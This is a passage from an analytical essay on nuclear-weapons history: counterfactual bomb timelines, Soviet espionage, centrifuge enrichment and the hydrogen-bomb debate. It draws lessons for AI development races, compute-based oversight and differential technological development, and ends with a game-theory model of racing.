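If the bomb had been delayed, governments would also have gone longer without the proof that Hiroshima provided. Before 1945, no government could be sure that a bomb was possible at a price it could afford. Ord likens the situation to an auction in which everybody pays their bid, including the losers. A government that spent too little would lose its money and get no weapon, so most held back. The first successful test removed the doubt about whether a bomb was feasible. Had progress been slower, one bold or lucky government might still have tested a bomb alone, and the others would have rushed to catch up. How far behind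 they were would have depended on how much cheap research they had already done.

A later bomb might have been easier to control. Stalin's distrust of the West was one obstacle to an early agreement, and he died in March 1953. If the bomb had appeared a year or two after his death, the Americans might have found his successors easier to deal with. If both sides had been close to a bomb, neither would have had to accept permanent inferiority.

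This is an attractive idea, but it depends on a delay of at least eight years and a good deal of luck. The United States was also reluctant to accept control, and Stalin's death would not have changed that. By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union might well have been hostile for reasons that had nothing to do with the bomb, so it would have appeared when they were already enemies, whereas in 1945 they were allies. And since nobody would have used one in war, the public might have feared it less and pressed less hard for an agreement.

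A delay would also have had disadvantages in 1945. Without the bomb, the war with Japan would have had to end through invasion, blockade, Soviet intervention or a negotiated surrender, and historians disagree about how long any of these would have taken. People who feared a German bomb also thought that delay might be fatal. They were wrong about Germany, but they could not have been certain of that in 1942.

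### A Soviet bomb without the spies

The last alternative assumes the United States built the bomb when it did, but changes how long its monopoly lasted. Soviet agents in the British and American projects supplied perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages. The Soviet Union received Cairncross's summary of the MAUD report, then learned in early 1942 that other countries were working on a bomb. It learned of the plutonium route in 1943 and received detailed accounts of the American design in 1945.

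Removing only Fuchs would be a smaller change to the record than removing all the agents. If MI5, the British security service, had refused him the clearance it gave him in 1941, it would have mattered less than his fame suggests, because other Soviet sources at Los Alamos could still have passed on much the same information. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that one of them, named Seborer, was identified more than seventy years later.

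Even without spies, Moscow would have known that something was going on. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading American physicists were disappearing from the journals, and guessed why. The American government also published an official account of the project on 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki. It left out some important secrets but described many of the methods, including those involving plutonium. The Soviets gained little from it because they already knew most of what it contained, but without the spies it would have been far more valuable to them.

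The spies seem to have influenced Stalin's decision to resume nuclear research in 1942. The New York Review of Books, also reviewing Holloway, says that the British report and news of a German project made him seriously consider doing so, even as German armies advanced into the country. Kirkus's review of *Stalin and the Bomb* says that the Soviets depended heavily on espionage to judge how seriously the West took the bomb. But this information did not lead to a large programme, and it took Hiroshima to make Soviet leaders hurry. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but still felt no urgency on the eve of its first test.

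Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, couldn't tell his colleagues that he was drawing on espionage, so he suggested promising lines of work in meetings and seminars, and they did the research themselves. The historian Mark Kramer told reporters that espionage had pointed Soviet scientists in the right direction, kept them from following false leads, and helped them more than they liked to admit.

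Ord gives the usual estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviets as one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because they learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Those dates are 29 months apart, but the earlier knowledge probably saved less time than that, because for most of the period the Soviet project was tiny and short of uranium. Spies were also not the only reason the programme moved quickly. According to Kurchatov, uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. The design information of 1945 probably saved more time than the earlier intelligence, since it arrived when the government was ready to spend.

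American forecasts provide a rough check on how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union, because the forecasters did not know how much the spies had taken. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate by physicists that the Soviets would need until about 1951 to build a bomb. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said they would need until at least 1952 and might not succeed before 1970. A history published by the CIA reports that American intelligence first put the date between 1950 and 1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, a year or two earlier than the more accurate forecasts. That gap fits the estimates of the time saved by espionage, though the forecasters may also have underrated Soviet industry or not known about the German uranium.

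Without espionage, the Soviet bomb would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, and the American monopoly might have lasted into the Korean War, which began in June 1950. The American hydrogen bomb might also have come later, because the discovery of Soviet spying may have encouraged the United States to seek a new lead. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) notes that Fuchs confessed four days before Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, in January 1950. It leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says the Fuchs revelations definitely influenced Truman's next one.

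### Lead, arrival and the political moment

| Alternative | Point of divergence | What else had to change | Likely result | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Army backs a plutonium project in mid-1940 | Theory of the bomb, access to a cyclotron, a reason to want the weapon | Probably still no bomb; a few in 1944 at best | Costs and timetables of the Manhattan Project and the V-2 | High that it was unlikely |
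| Earlier American bomb | Briggs passes on the MAUD report in July 1941 | Washington commits sooner and on a large enough scale | Bomb two or three months earlier, perhaps before Germany's surrender | Dates of the report, the commitment and the surrender | Moderate |
| British bomb in wartime | Britain goes ahead alone in 1941 | Far more money and labour | Failure before the end of the war | Cost overruns; the British test of 1952 | High |
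| Equal British partnership | Churchill accepts Roosevelt's offer at once | American leaders honour the bargain after 1945 | British bomb a few years before 1952 | Fate of the Quebec Agreement | Low to moderate |
| No crash programme | Roosevelt funds only research | The war with Japan ends some other way | Bomb years later, with a short lead or none | Short gaps for hydrogen bombs and missiles | Moderate on the short lead |
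| Bomb after Stalin | The delay lasts beyond March 1953 | Both sides become readier to agree | Unclear | Stalin's distrust of the West | Low |
| No Soviet espionage | Soviet intelligence has no sources in the Allied projects | Nothing else on this scale | Soviet bomb in 1950 or 1951 | Historians' estimates; American forecasts | Fairly high |

The cases suggest that a lead in ideas matters little unless someone funds its development. Britain was ahead in theory in 1941 but far behind within about a year. Germany began official work in 1939 and never built a working reactor. An AI programme whose only advantage is a better method would therefore probably lose that advantage to a rival with more money and computing power, particularly if the method leaks. Ord estimates that under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough.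 His range comes from one very successful spying effort, so it shows that ideas can leak quickly but does not reliably predict how long a leak would take.

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, partly because it made its main effort only after Hiroshima. With hydrogen bombs and missiles, when both superpowers were spending heavily, the gap shrank to one to three years. AI looks more like the second situation. Several companies are spending heavily at the same time, and the others learn from each public release what is possible. The leader in AI should therefore plan for a lead shorter than four years. The argument fails if the followers can't get enough computing power, or if the leader's own systems speed up its research so much that the gap widens.

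The political circumstances in which nuclear weapons arrived are the hardest part of their history to learn from. If the first atomic bomb had been ready three months earlier, it could have been used on Germany. If the Soviet bomb had come a year or two later, the Soviet Union would not have had one when the Korean War began. A company or government could change when AI arrives by that much by hurrying or holding back, so the choice matters. But nobody in 1942 could have known that Germany would surrender three months before Hiroshima, or that Stalin would die in 1953. Developers who slow down to finish their safety work can predict what they will gain, but those who slow down in the hope of better leaders might get worse ones.

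## If the technical steps had come in a different order

Nobody planned the order in which nuclear technologies developed. American engineers got expensive methods of enriching uranium to work before anyone had a cheap one. Governments built bombs before power stations. The hydrogen bomb followed the atomic bomb by only seven years, and countries reached no arms control agreement in between. A different order might have changed how many countries could build nuclear weapons and how easily others could detect their efforts.

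### A cheap method before the expensive ones

A uranium bomb needs a rare form of the metal, and the plants that separated it from the common form were the Manhattan Project's largest expense. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes R. Scott Kemp, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, on the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a few dozen people with centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in a space the size of a school cafeteria, with one diesel generator for power.

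The Americans preferred the centrifuge at first. In 1941 they gave it nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012), which summarizes a history by Kemp. But the project usually entrusted each method to one leading scientist, and in Kemp's view the centrifuge's champion, Jesse Beams, never got beyond a flawed design. A group of German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union solved the problem in the early 1950s, using engineering that was mostly about fifty years old. Kemp concludes that a centrifuge could have worked during the war. Ord agrees, but he relies on Kemp, so his agreement is not independent support.

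Histories give different dates for the end of the American centrifuge. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) says a committee cancelled it on 12 November 1942, while Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* says the project abandoned it in early 1944. There were two decisions. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* explains that in November 1942 the committee chose other methods for its full-scale plants, on the advice of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and the chemist James Conant. The committee kept funding some centrifuge research, which Groves ended on 19 January 1944. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), written for senior officials, confirms that by December 1942 the work had shrunk to "limited scientific research". The November 1942 decision therefore ended the centrifuge's chance of producing a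 wartime bomb, though research continued for another fourteen months.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford once worked for Edward Teller, the physicist who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, Benford recalls Teller telling him over lunch that the 1942 decision to drop the centrifuge was a mistake that cost more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. Benford adds that six more months of work would have solved the centrifuge's problems "without question", and that the United States would have had a bomb in the spring of 1944. He imagines the result in his novel *The Berlin Project*.

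In Boing Boing's *Making a Better World War II* (2017), Benford says that his father-in-law, Karl Cohen, also thought the bomb could have come earlier. But in his memoirs, Teller credits the one-year estimate to Cohen and adds the condition "If Dr. Cohen is right", so the two are not independent sources. Cohen had also helped to develop the centrifuge, the method that lost, by working on its theory during the war.

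The technical record supports Cohen more than the committee's decision suggests. In autumn 1942, Beams's machine achieved only 60% of the theoretical separation, and the full-size model kept breaking down. But Reed finds that by early 1944 engineers had run a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and that smaller machines were nearly reaching their theoretical performance.

Even so, a gain of a whole year looks unlikely. Reed's slides for the same talk list an estimate from December 1943 that a centrifuge plant would reach partial output by December 1945 and full output by September 1946. By then the programme had spent a year on a small budget. If full support from November 1942 had brought the whole schedule forward by thirteen months, partial output would have begun in November 1944 and full output in August 1945, the month Hiroshima was bombed. This is a rough calculation,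 and extra money might have saved more time. But it might also have saved less, because on Kemp's account the centrifuge needed a better design more than it needed money. A second team starting from a different design would have been more likely to succeed than the first team with another six months.

A working wartime centrifuge would have mattered more for the countries that came next. Soviet spies would probably have learned of it, as they did of much else, and Moscow could then have copied a cheaper method, which might have shortened the American monopoly. But few other countries could have followed at once. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier to centrifuges disappeared only slowly, in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up with once-advanced tools.

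In fact, the Americans lost interest in the cheap method, the centrifuge, because the expensive one had succeeded. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, recounts that the United States had led in centrifuge design, abandoned the technology while it was still immature, and later learned from its spies that the Soviets had made important advances. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian among the prisoners who had solved the problem, left the Soviet Union in 1956 and showed Europeans and Americans how to build the machines. The United States tried to make the subject secret again in 1960, but by then European scientists were working on it freely.

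Around that time Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee warned that bomb material was coming within reach of "many nations". Time's *Science*, which quoted him, said that Mao, Castro or Nasser might soon have a bomb. Gore was right about the material. Kemp counts at least twenty countries that have built or acquired centrifuge technology, and Jenkins, in an article on Kemp's work, says that thirteen of twenty states with enrichment plants built them without outside help. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Mao got his in 1964 by the old, expensive method, and Castro and Nasser never got one.

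Kemp attributes the gap to motives. Most countries that could build a bomb, including Italy and Sweden, decided that good relations with other countries mattered more. A few states, such as Libya, seem to have failed because they couldn't organize the research. Kemp concludes that governments should rely less on controlling technology and focus more on why states want weapons. He doesn't want to abolish the controls, since they still slow a programme down.

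An enrichment method that uses little power is also harder to detect. Wellerstein describes how the CIA once studied a magazine photograph of a Soviet electrical station and worked out, over several months, that a lot of power was going somewhere unexplained. This led it to a diffusion plant it hadn't known about. A centrifuge plant that runs on one generator leaves no such trace, and in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp judges secret centrifuge programmes enormously difficult to detect.

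### Power stations before bombs

Nuclear weapons came before nuclear power, and Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that this order has held nuclear power back ever since. The essay imagines that Germany recovers from the Depression in the early 1930s and Hitler never takes power. Without a war, no government pays for a huge nuclear project. Scientists build a few research reactors over many years, somebody asks whether reactors can produce electricity at a reasonable price, and regulators treat them like any other power station.

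In reality, the same American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the weapons programme and oversaw civil reactors. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956 and was the first nuclear power station according to the essay, existed mainly to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor in the first American station was originally meant for an aircraft carrier. The type of reactor that now dominates the industry began in submarines. It suited the navy because it was compact, and the navy cared much less about cost. The essay suggests that a civil industry might have chosen a design less prone to melting down.

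The development of nuclear technology for weapons first also affected public opinion. Protests against American missiles strengthened the German movement against nuclear power, and surveys since the 1970s have found that more people support nuclear plants when the question mentions generating electricity. This may be because people otherwise associate the plants with bombs, or the wording may just remind them of a benefit.

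The essay calls its own argument speculative. Its counterfactual removes Hitler and the Second World War as well as the military start, so it can't show which of these made the difference. Bush's 1942 report also gives a reason to doubt that nuclear electricity would have flourished even in that scenario. Less than two weeks after the first chain reaction, and before the arms race began, the report warned that power from reactors might not be very cheap, because the high cost of the plant would offset the saving on fuel. It predicted that the first reactors would go to places without coal, oil or water power.

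France is a better test than a hypothetical Germany. It also built its first reactors for weapons, and it now gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany never built a bomb and has closed its last reactors. Starting with weapons may well have influenced which reactors the industry built and who regulated them, but later energy decisions evidently mattered at least as much.

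Starting with electricity would also have had a drawback that the essay hardly discusses. Bush's report called it "decidedly unfortunate" that a power reactor inevitably produces material that could probably be used in a bomb. If power had come first, many countries might have had reactors, and engineers who understood them, before any government saw a reason to inspect them. Hiroshima gave governments that reason when almost no country besides the United States had a reactor. Developing power stations first might have led to cleaner air, but also to more nuclear-armed states.

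### A pause before the hydrogen bomb

In the third alternative, weapons development would have stopped after the atomic bomb. Galison and Bernstein (1989) describe an American debate about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, whether it would weaken the existing arsenal, and whether a country could in good conscience build a weapon it was likely to use against civilians.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but unanimously advised against it. Its members disagreed about what to do instead and wrote two annexes. Six said the United States should never build the weapon and should set an example by saying so. In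 the minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb an evil thing "considered in any light", but made their refusal conditional on other countries. They proposed that Washington invite every nation to join in a pledge not to develop it.

Fermi and Rabi thought this pledge could work without inspectors. A country could not get far in developing a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs to retaliate with. President Truman did not take up the idea, and on 31 January 1950 he ordered work on the weapon to continue.

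The proposal came back in 1952, when the Americans had a design they expected to work and had scheduled a test for 1 November, three days before a presidential election. A State Department disarmament panel, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Vannevar Bush, suggested postponing the test so that the next president could first seek an agreement with Moscow that neither side would hold such tests. Bush later said that this was the only kind of agreement he had thought possible, because it would have been self-policing. The government held the test on the planned date.

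McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in the 1980s that the United States had missed a real chance to stop the hydrogen bomb. Barton Bernstein examined whether that chance had existed in his 1989 article *Crossing the Rubicon*. The argument for a missed chance rests more on the fact that nobody asked Stalin than on any sign that he would have agreed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) goes further in an attack on Teller's career, saying that the Soviet Union built its hydrogen bomb after hearing of his.

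The Soviet evidence counts heavily against that last claim. In 1954 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote that the Soviets might or might not have had a hydrogen bomb programme by 1949. According to an editor's note to his essay, they began one in 1949, if not earlier. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the work in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on either way.

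An early Soviet start doesn't rule out a test ban, however, because the 1952 proposal would have allowed research and stopped only the explosions. Sakharov's testimony is stronger evidence against a ban, since it suggests that Stalin would have suspected a trap and refused to sign. But Stalin died four months after the American test, and his successors might have been willing to sign. They might also have waited until their own first thermonuclear device was ready, as it was by August 1953.

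Offering a pause would have been less dangerous than its opponents feared. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later worked out a bad case in which the United States did nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953, then took as long to test a hydrogen bomb as it did after Truman's order. Its test would have come in about April 1956, five months after the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb. During those months the United States would still have had a large stock of atomic bombs, as Fermi and Rabi had pointed out. The offer would probably have failed, but it was worth making.

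Benford's alternative route to stopping the hydrogen bomb is much less plausible. He speculates that using atomic bombs in 1944 would have led to a treaty banning hydrogen bombs. But in his story atomic bombs prove decisive on the battlefield, and generals who had just won a war with them seem unlikely to have wanted a ban on a more powerful kind.

### Who can follow, and what inspectors can see

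The first method discovered largely determines who else can build the technology and what outsiders can check, at least until someone finds a better method. Only a few states could afford diffusion plants, which were large enough for spies to find. A hydrogen bomb needed a test that other countries could detect, so Fermi and Rabi could propose a ban without inspectors. Once a cheaper method arrives, controls designed for the old one may stay in place but fail to restrict what the new one requires. Kemp makes this complaint about export controls from the 1950s.

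Kemp's evidence is about centrifuges, so applying it to AI is an inference beyond his work. The most capable AI systems so far have come from methods that need vast amounts of compute. As at Oak Ridge, this keeps the number of developers small, and their data centres are hard to hide. If someone finds a method that needs far less compute, more people will be able to build such systems, and inspectors who watch large data centres will not notice these new developers. In both cases, a high price seems to limit how many others can follow the first developers.

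AI is likely to move from an expensive method to a cheap one sooner than uranium enrichment did. American officials neglected the centrifuge for years because diffusion already gave them what they wanted and the government paid for it. AI companies pay for their own compute and compete on price, so they have a strong incentive to look for savings. A cheap method could also spread faster, because a research paper may be enough to share a better way of training a model, while each country that wanted centrifuges had to build and run a factory.

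Another difference between nuclear weapons and AI favours whoever is ahead in AI. A country gets much of the benefit of nuclear weapons from its first few bombs, so a cheap way to make them greatly helps a weak state. In AI, a company with a hundred times as much compute as its rivals can use the cheap method too, and may stay well ahead of them. Cheap methods therefore threaten the leader's position less than they threaten a policy of keeping some dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of everyone's hands. Whether limits on chips can still help as the need for compute falls is a separate question.

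AI has so far followed roughly the order that Slow Boring wanted for nuclear power, with commercial products before most military uses. This order may make the public more comfortable with AI. It also raises a danger similar to the one in Bush's report, because the systems companies sell for ordinary work may have abilities useful in a weapon.

### Safety methods before dangerous ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive, a policy he calls differential technological development. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. He thinks if research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is technically possible. On that assumption, a government can't prevent a dangerous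 technology forever, but it may be able to have protection against it ready first.

Nuclear history has examples of safety technology arriving both after and before the weapons. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe from 1954, but Kennedy did not order coded locks for them until 1962. For those eight years, preventing unauthorized use depended largely on guards and discipline. With the hydrogen bomb, a protective technology came first. American aircraft could already detect a distant nuclear test in 1949, three years before anyone tested a hydrogen bomb. Without that ability, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have meant very little. Having the means to check an agreement made a pause possible, but Washington chose not to seek one.

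For AI, the policy would mean learning how to control very capable systems, and how to check what they can do, before anyone builds them. Bostrom's book is about AI, so his principle applies to it directly. The nuclear examples are an addition to his argument and support it only partly.

One difficulty is that the same work can serve both safe and dangerous purposes, as a power reactor does when it makes plutonium. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method of training language models on human judgements of their answers. This made the models more obedient but also much easier to sell, which brought in more money for building stronger ones. Speeding up a safety method can therefore speed up the dangerous technology too. It may also be impossible to test some safety methods until capable enough systems exist, in which case the most anyone can arrange is a pause between building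 such a system and releasing it.

Choosing the right order also requires foresight, and the centrifuge shows how hard that is. In November 1942 a small committee with the best information in the world and complete secrecy decided which methods to fund. It chose by speed, as it had to in wartime, and had no reason to think that the centrifuge, which it rejected, would one day make bomb material available to twenty countries. No committee has comparable authority over AI research. Holding back a dangerous method requires knowing which method will win and getting rivals to agree, but a government or a charity can pay for more safety work without either.

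## Is AI development a race like the wartime bomb projects?

It is hard to get rivals to hold back a technology when each believes that the others are racing for it. The Americans of 1942 believed this about Germany, and many people in Washington now believe it about China. A competition is a race, in the sense that makes it dangerous, if it meets these conditions:

- At least two rivals are trying to reach the same goal.
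- Whoever gets there first wins something that the others can't easily recover.
- A competitor can go faster by taking less care.

A race is actual if all three conditions hold, and believed if at least one side thinks they do. A believed race is enough to make people cut corners, since they act on what they think their rivals are doing. Ending an actual race may need an agreement between the rivals, but good information could end a race that one side only imagines.

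### Sprints against rivals who were not running

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that well-meaning American experts twice sprinted against a rival who was not sprinting. The first sprint was the Manhattan Project, which Leo Szilard and other refugees had urged because they feared a German bomb. In June 1942, the German leadership decided against a full programme after hearing that a bomb would take three or four years. Most of the American effort came after that decision. Belfield thinks the sprint may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

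The second was the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik into orbit in October. In November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets might have several hundred missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

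In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had deliberately given up the crash effort he would have needed for a first strike, while boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The boast suited Khrushchev by making him look stronger than he was, but it also helped persuade the Americans to build more.

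Belfield adds two shorter examples. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets made only 93 of the type the Americans feared. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made the same mistake. It ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because it assumed the Americans were cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons. But President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

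One reader objected that Belfield had chosen the cases that suited him. At other times the rival really was racing, as the Soviets were with the hydrogen bomb, and most American forecasts put the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it actually came. Belfield replied that he wanted to give people a story to remember when somebody tells them they are in a race, and had not tried to show which mistake is more common. A few cases are enough for that purpose. They show that clever people with access to secrets can be wrong about a rival for years, but we can't tell from them how likely it is that Americans are wrong about China.

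### What the Allies knew about Germany

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. This assumption was prudent and, for the physics, largely correct. His warning also supported his request for a faster American programme.

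Evidence against a German bomb began to reach Britain at about the same time. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, describes how Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist spying for the British, learned of the German decision from physicists at a Berlin restaurant. Reginald Jones, who ran scientific intelligence in London, noticed that German journals had started to print fission research dating from 1940 and 1941. He inferred that the authorities had kept the research secret while they hoped for a bomb, and now saw no need for secrecy.

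Watson says that Britain therefore knew the truth from mid-1942 and kept it from Washington until the very end of 1943. "Knew" may be too strong, because the reports could have been a deception, as many American intelligence officers suspected. British intelligence seems to have reached a settled view only towards the end of 1943. By then its agents could follow Werner Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would expect if he were building a secret weapon, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need.

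The British told the Americans that a German bomb was unlikely, but the work went on. In January 1944 General Groves wrote to Field Marshal Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed but could not safely treat the matter as closed. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressmen that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling them that it had been in one earlier. In November a scientific mission that followed the Allied armies concluded from captured papers that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, then left Los Alamos because his reason for being there was gone, but none of his colleagues followed.

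The work continued partly because nobody could prove there was no German bomb, and Groves treated any remaining doubt as reason enough to go on. People who have spent years on a project also seldom want to stop just before it works. The programme's purpose was changing too. In 1943 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that its emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. According to Watson, many officials in London wanted a bomb whatever the Germans did.

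Watson suggests that the Allies might never have built the bomb if Britain had shared its intelligence in 1942. This looks doubtful, since Groves had much better evidence in 1944 and carried on. But it isn't absurd, because in the summer of 1942 the project had spent very little of its money and had fewer people committed to it. Fear of a rival is a much better explanation for why the Manhattan Project began than for why it was finished.

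### Was it wrong to race?

The Americans were probably right to race at first. Germany had started early, and German and American research was at a similar stage until 1942. Racing unnecessarily would waste a great deal of money, but wrongly holding back might leave Hitler as the only leader with atomic bombs, so even a small chance of a German bomb was a good reason to hurry. A commenter on Belfield's essay made roughly this argument and accused him of hindsight, though Belfield had already conceded that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew.

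The argument has limits. It justifies spending on intelligence at least as much as spending on bombs, yet Groves set up a dedicated group to study the German programme only in late 1943, more than a year after he took charge. By then, the growing size and cost of the American plants was also evidence against Germany secretly building similar ones under Allied bombing. Governments can also keep using the argument indefinitely, because they can nearly always say that they can't rule out a rival.

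In 1942, even a small chance that Germany was ahead seemed enough to justify racing to build the bomb, because an unnecessary race looked far less harmful than a Nazi victory. If hurrying to build AI could itself cause a catastrophe, as many AI researchers fear, then an unnecessary race could also be disastrous, and a small chance that a rival is ahead is not enough to justify one.

### Are there real rivals in AI?

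The competitors in AI are publicly known. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. The American companies don't need spies to know about one another because they can buy one another's products.

Chinese developers are also visibly close to American ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind. Anyone could download R1 and compare it with OpenAI's model. One such comparison doesn't measure the gap across the whole field, and it doesn't cover unreleased models. But the Allies never had this kind of evidence about Germany's bomb project.

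However, a country can be close to its rival without racing it. In early 1942 German physicists were roughly level with the Americans, but their government then chose not to build a bomb. In August 1957 the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but it built only four. In both cases the Americans were broadly right about their rival's capabilities but wrong about its decisions.

Some writers think Washington is making the same mistake about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the story of a race rests on basic misconceptions about Chinese priorities. It quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Cipher Brief describes Chinese AI as a set of companies competing for customers. Zhipu AI gets over 60% of its revenue from services to businesses,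 and MiniMax gets roughly 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud computing services.

This evidence weakens the picture of a single Chinese project aimed at overtaking America, but it is less reassuring than the 1961 discovery that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles. No country builds an atomic bomb by accident. But if better software leads to transformative AI, Chinese companies could develop it while only trying to sell better software, even if their government isn't racing to build it. Belfield's warning therefore applies less strongly to AI than it did to the missile gap.

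Developers' motives are harder to establish than the fact that they compete. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something so dangerous, and found them "eerily similar" to the arguments AI developers and commentators use today. That is some evidence of a shared mechanism, but people don't always give their real reasons. A company that would build the technology for profit anyway has a strong incentive to mention a dangerous rival, as Compton had when he wanted a faster programme.

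### A prize that pays along the way

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, and everyone could tell when it had been reached. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AI is a long, society-wide effort with no such endpoint, and that what matters is how well a country uses it. If so, being first to a particular model may bring little advantage. This view may be wrong if one system speeds up research so much that nobody else can catch up. But nobody has agreed on a test that would show the race is over, so a developer who feels behind can always find a reason to keep racing.

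A larger difference between the bomb projects and AI is commercial. The American government started its bomb project, paid for it and owned the result, which earned nothing. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" for this reason. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the investment, intellectual property and main actors in AI are private. He mentions an estimate that the business could be worth $14 quadrillion, but allows that it may be wildly overstated.

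Revenue makes losing the AI race less damaging, because a company in second or fifth place can still sell its models, whereas half a bomb was useless in 1945. But revenue also gives companies a reason to keep racing when they fear no rival. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, while stopping the AI boom might well cause one. If Washington learned tomorrow that China had given up on advanced AI, American companies would still have to satisfy investors and compete with one another. The wartime project continued for about a year after its rival was gone, but AI development could continue indefinitely without a foreign rival.

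### Prisoners, drivers and hunters

Strategists use simple games to describe rivalries like this. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies three of them to AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects questioned separately would do better if both kept silent, but each has a reason to betray the other. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the stag hunt, two hunters can share a stag if they cooperate, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone.

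The table ranks the results for one side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other side has the same ranking with the roles reversed.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| We race, they take care | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| We take care, they race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in the last two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, losing to the rival is worse than both sides racing, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In chicken, both sides racing is the worst result, so a side that is sure the other will race should give way. Each side therefore has a reason to look as if it will never give way, and the danger is that both succeed. In the stag hunt, each side prefers to take care as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

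Whether AI is more like the first game or the second depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and a disaster costs 1,000. A disaster can happen only if both sides race, and its probability is then *p*. If there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning. A side that loses, or holds back while the other races, gets *L*. Racing in reply to a racing rival is better than holding back when

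(1 − *p*)(50 + *L*/2) − 1,000*p* > *L*.

Racing makes sense only when the chance of disaster is below about 5% if losing is merely disappointing (*L* = 0), but it makes sense even at 83% if losing is almost as bad as the disaster itself (*L* = −900). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about racing, for example because one of them thinks living under a rival's AI would be tolerable.

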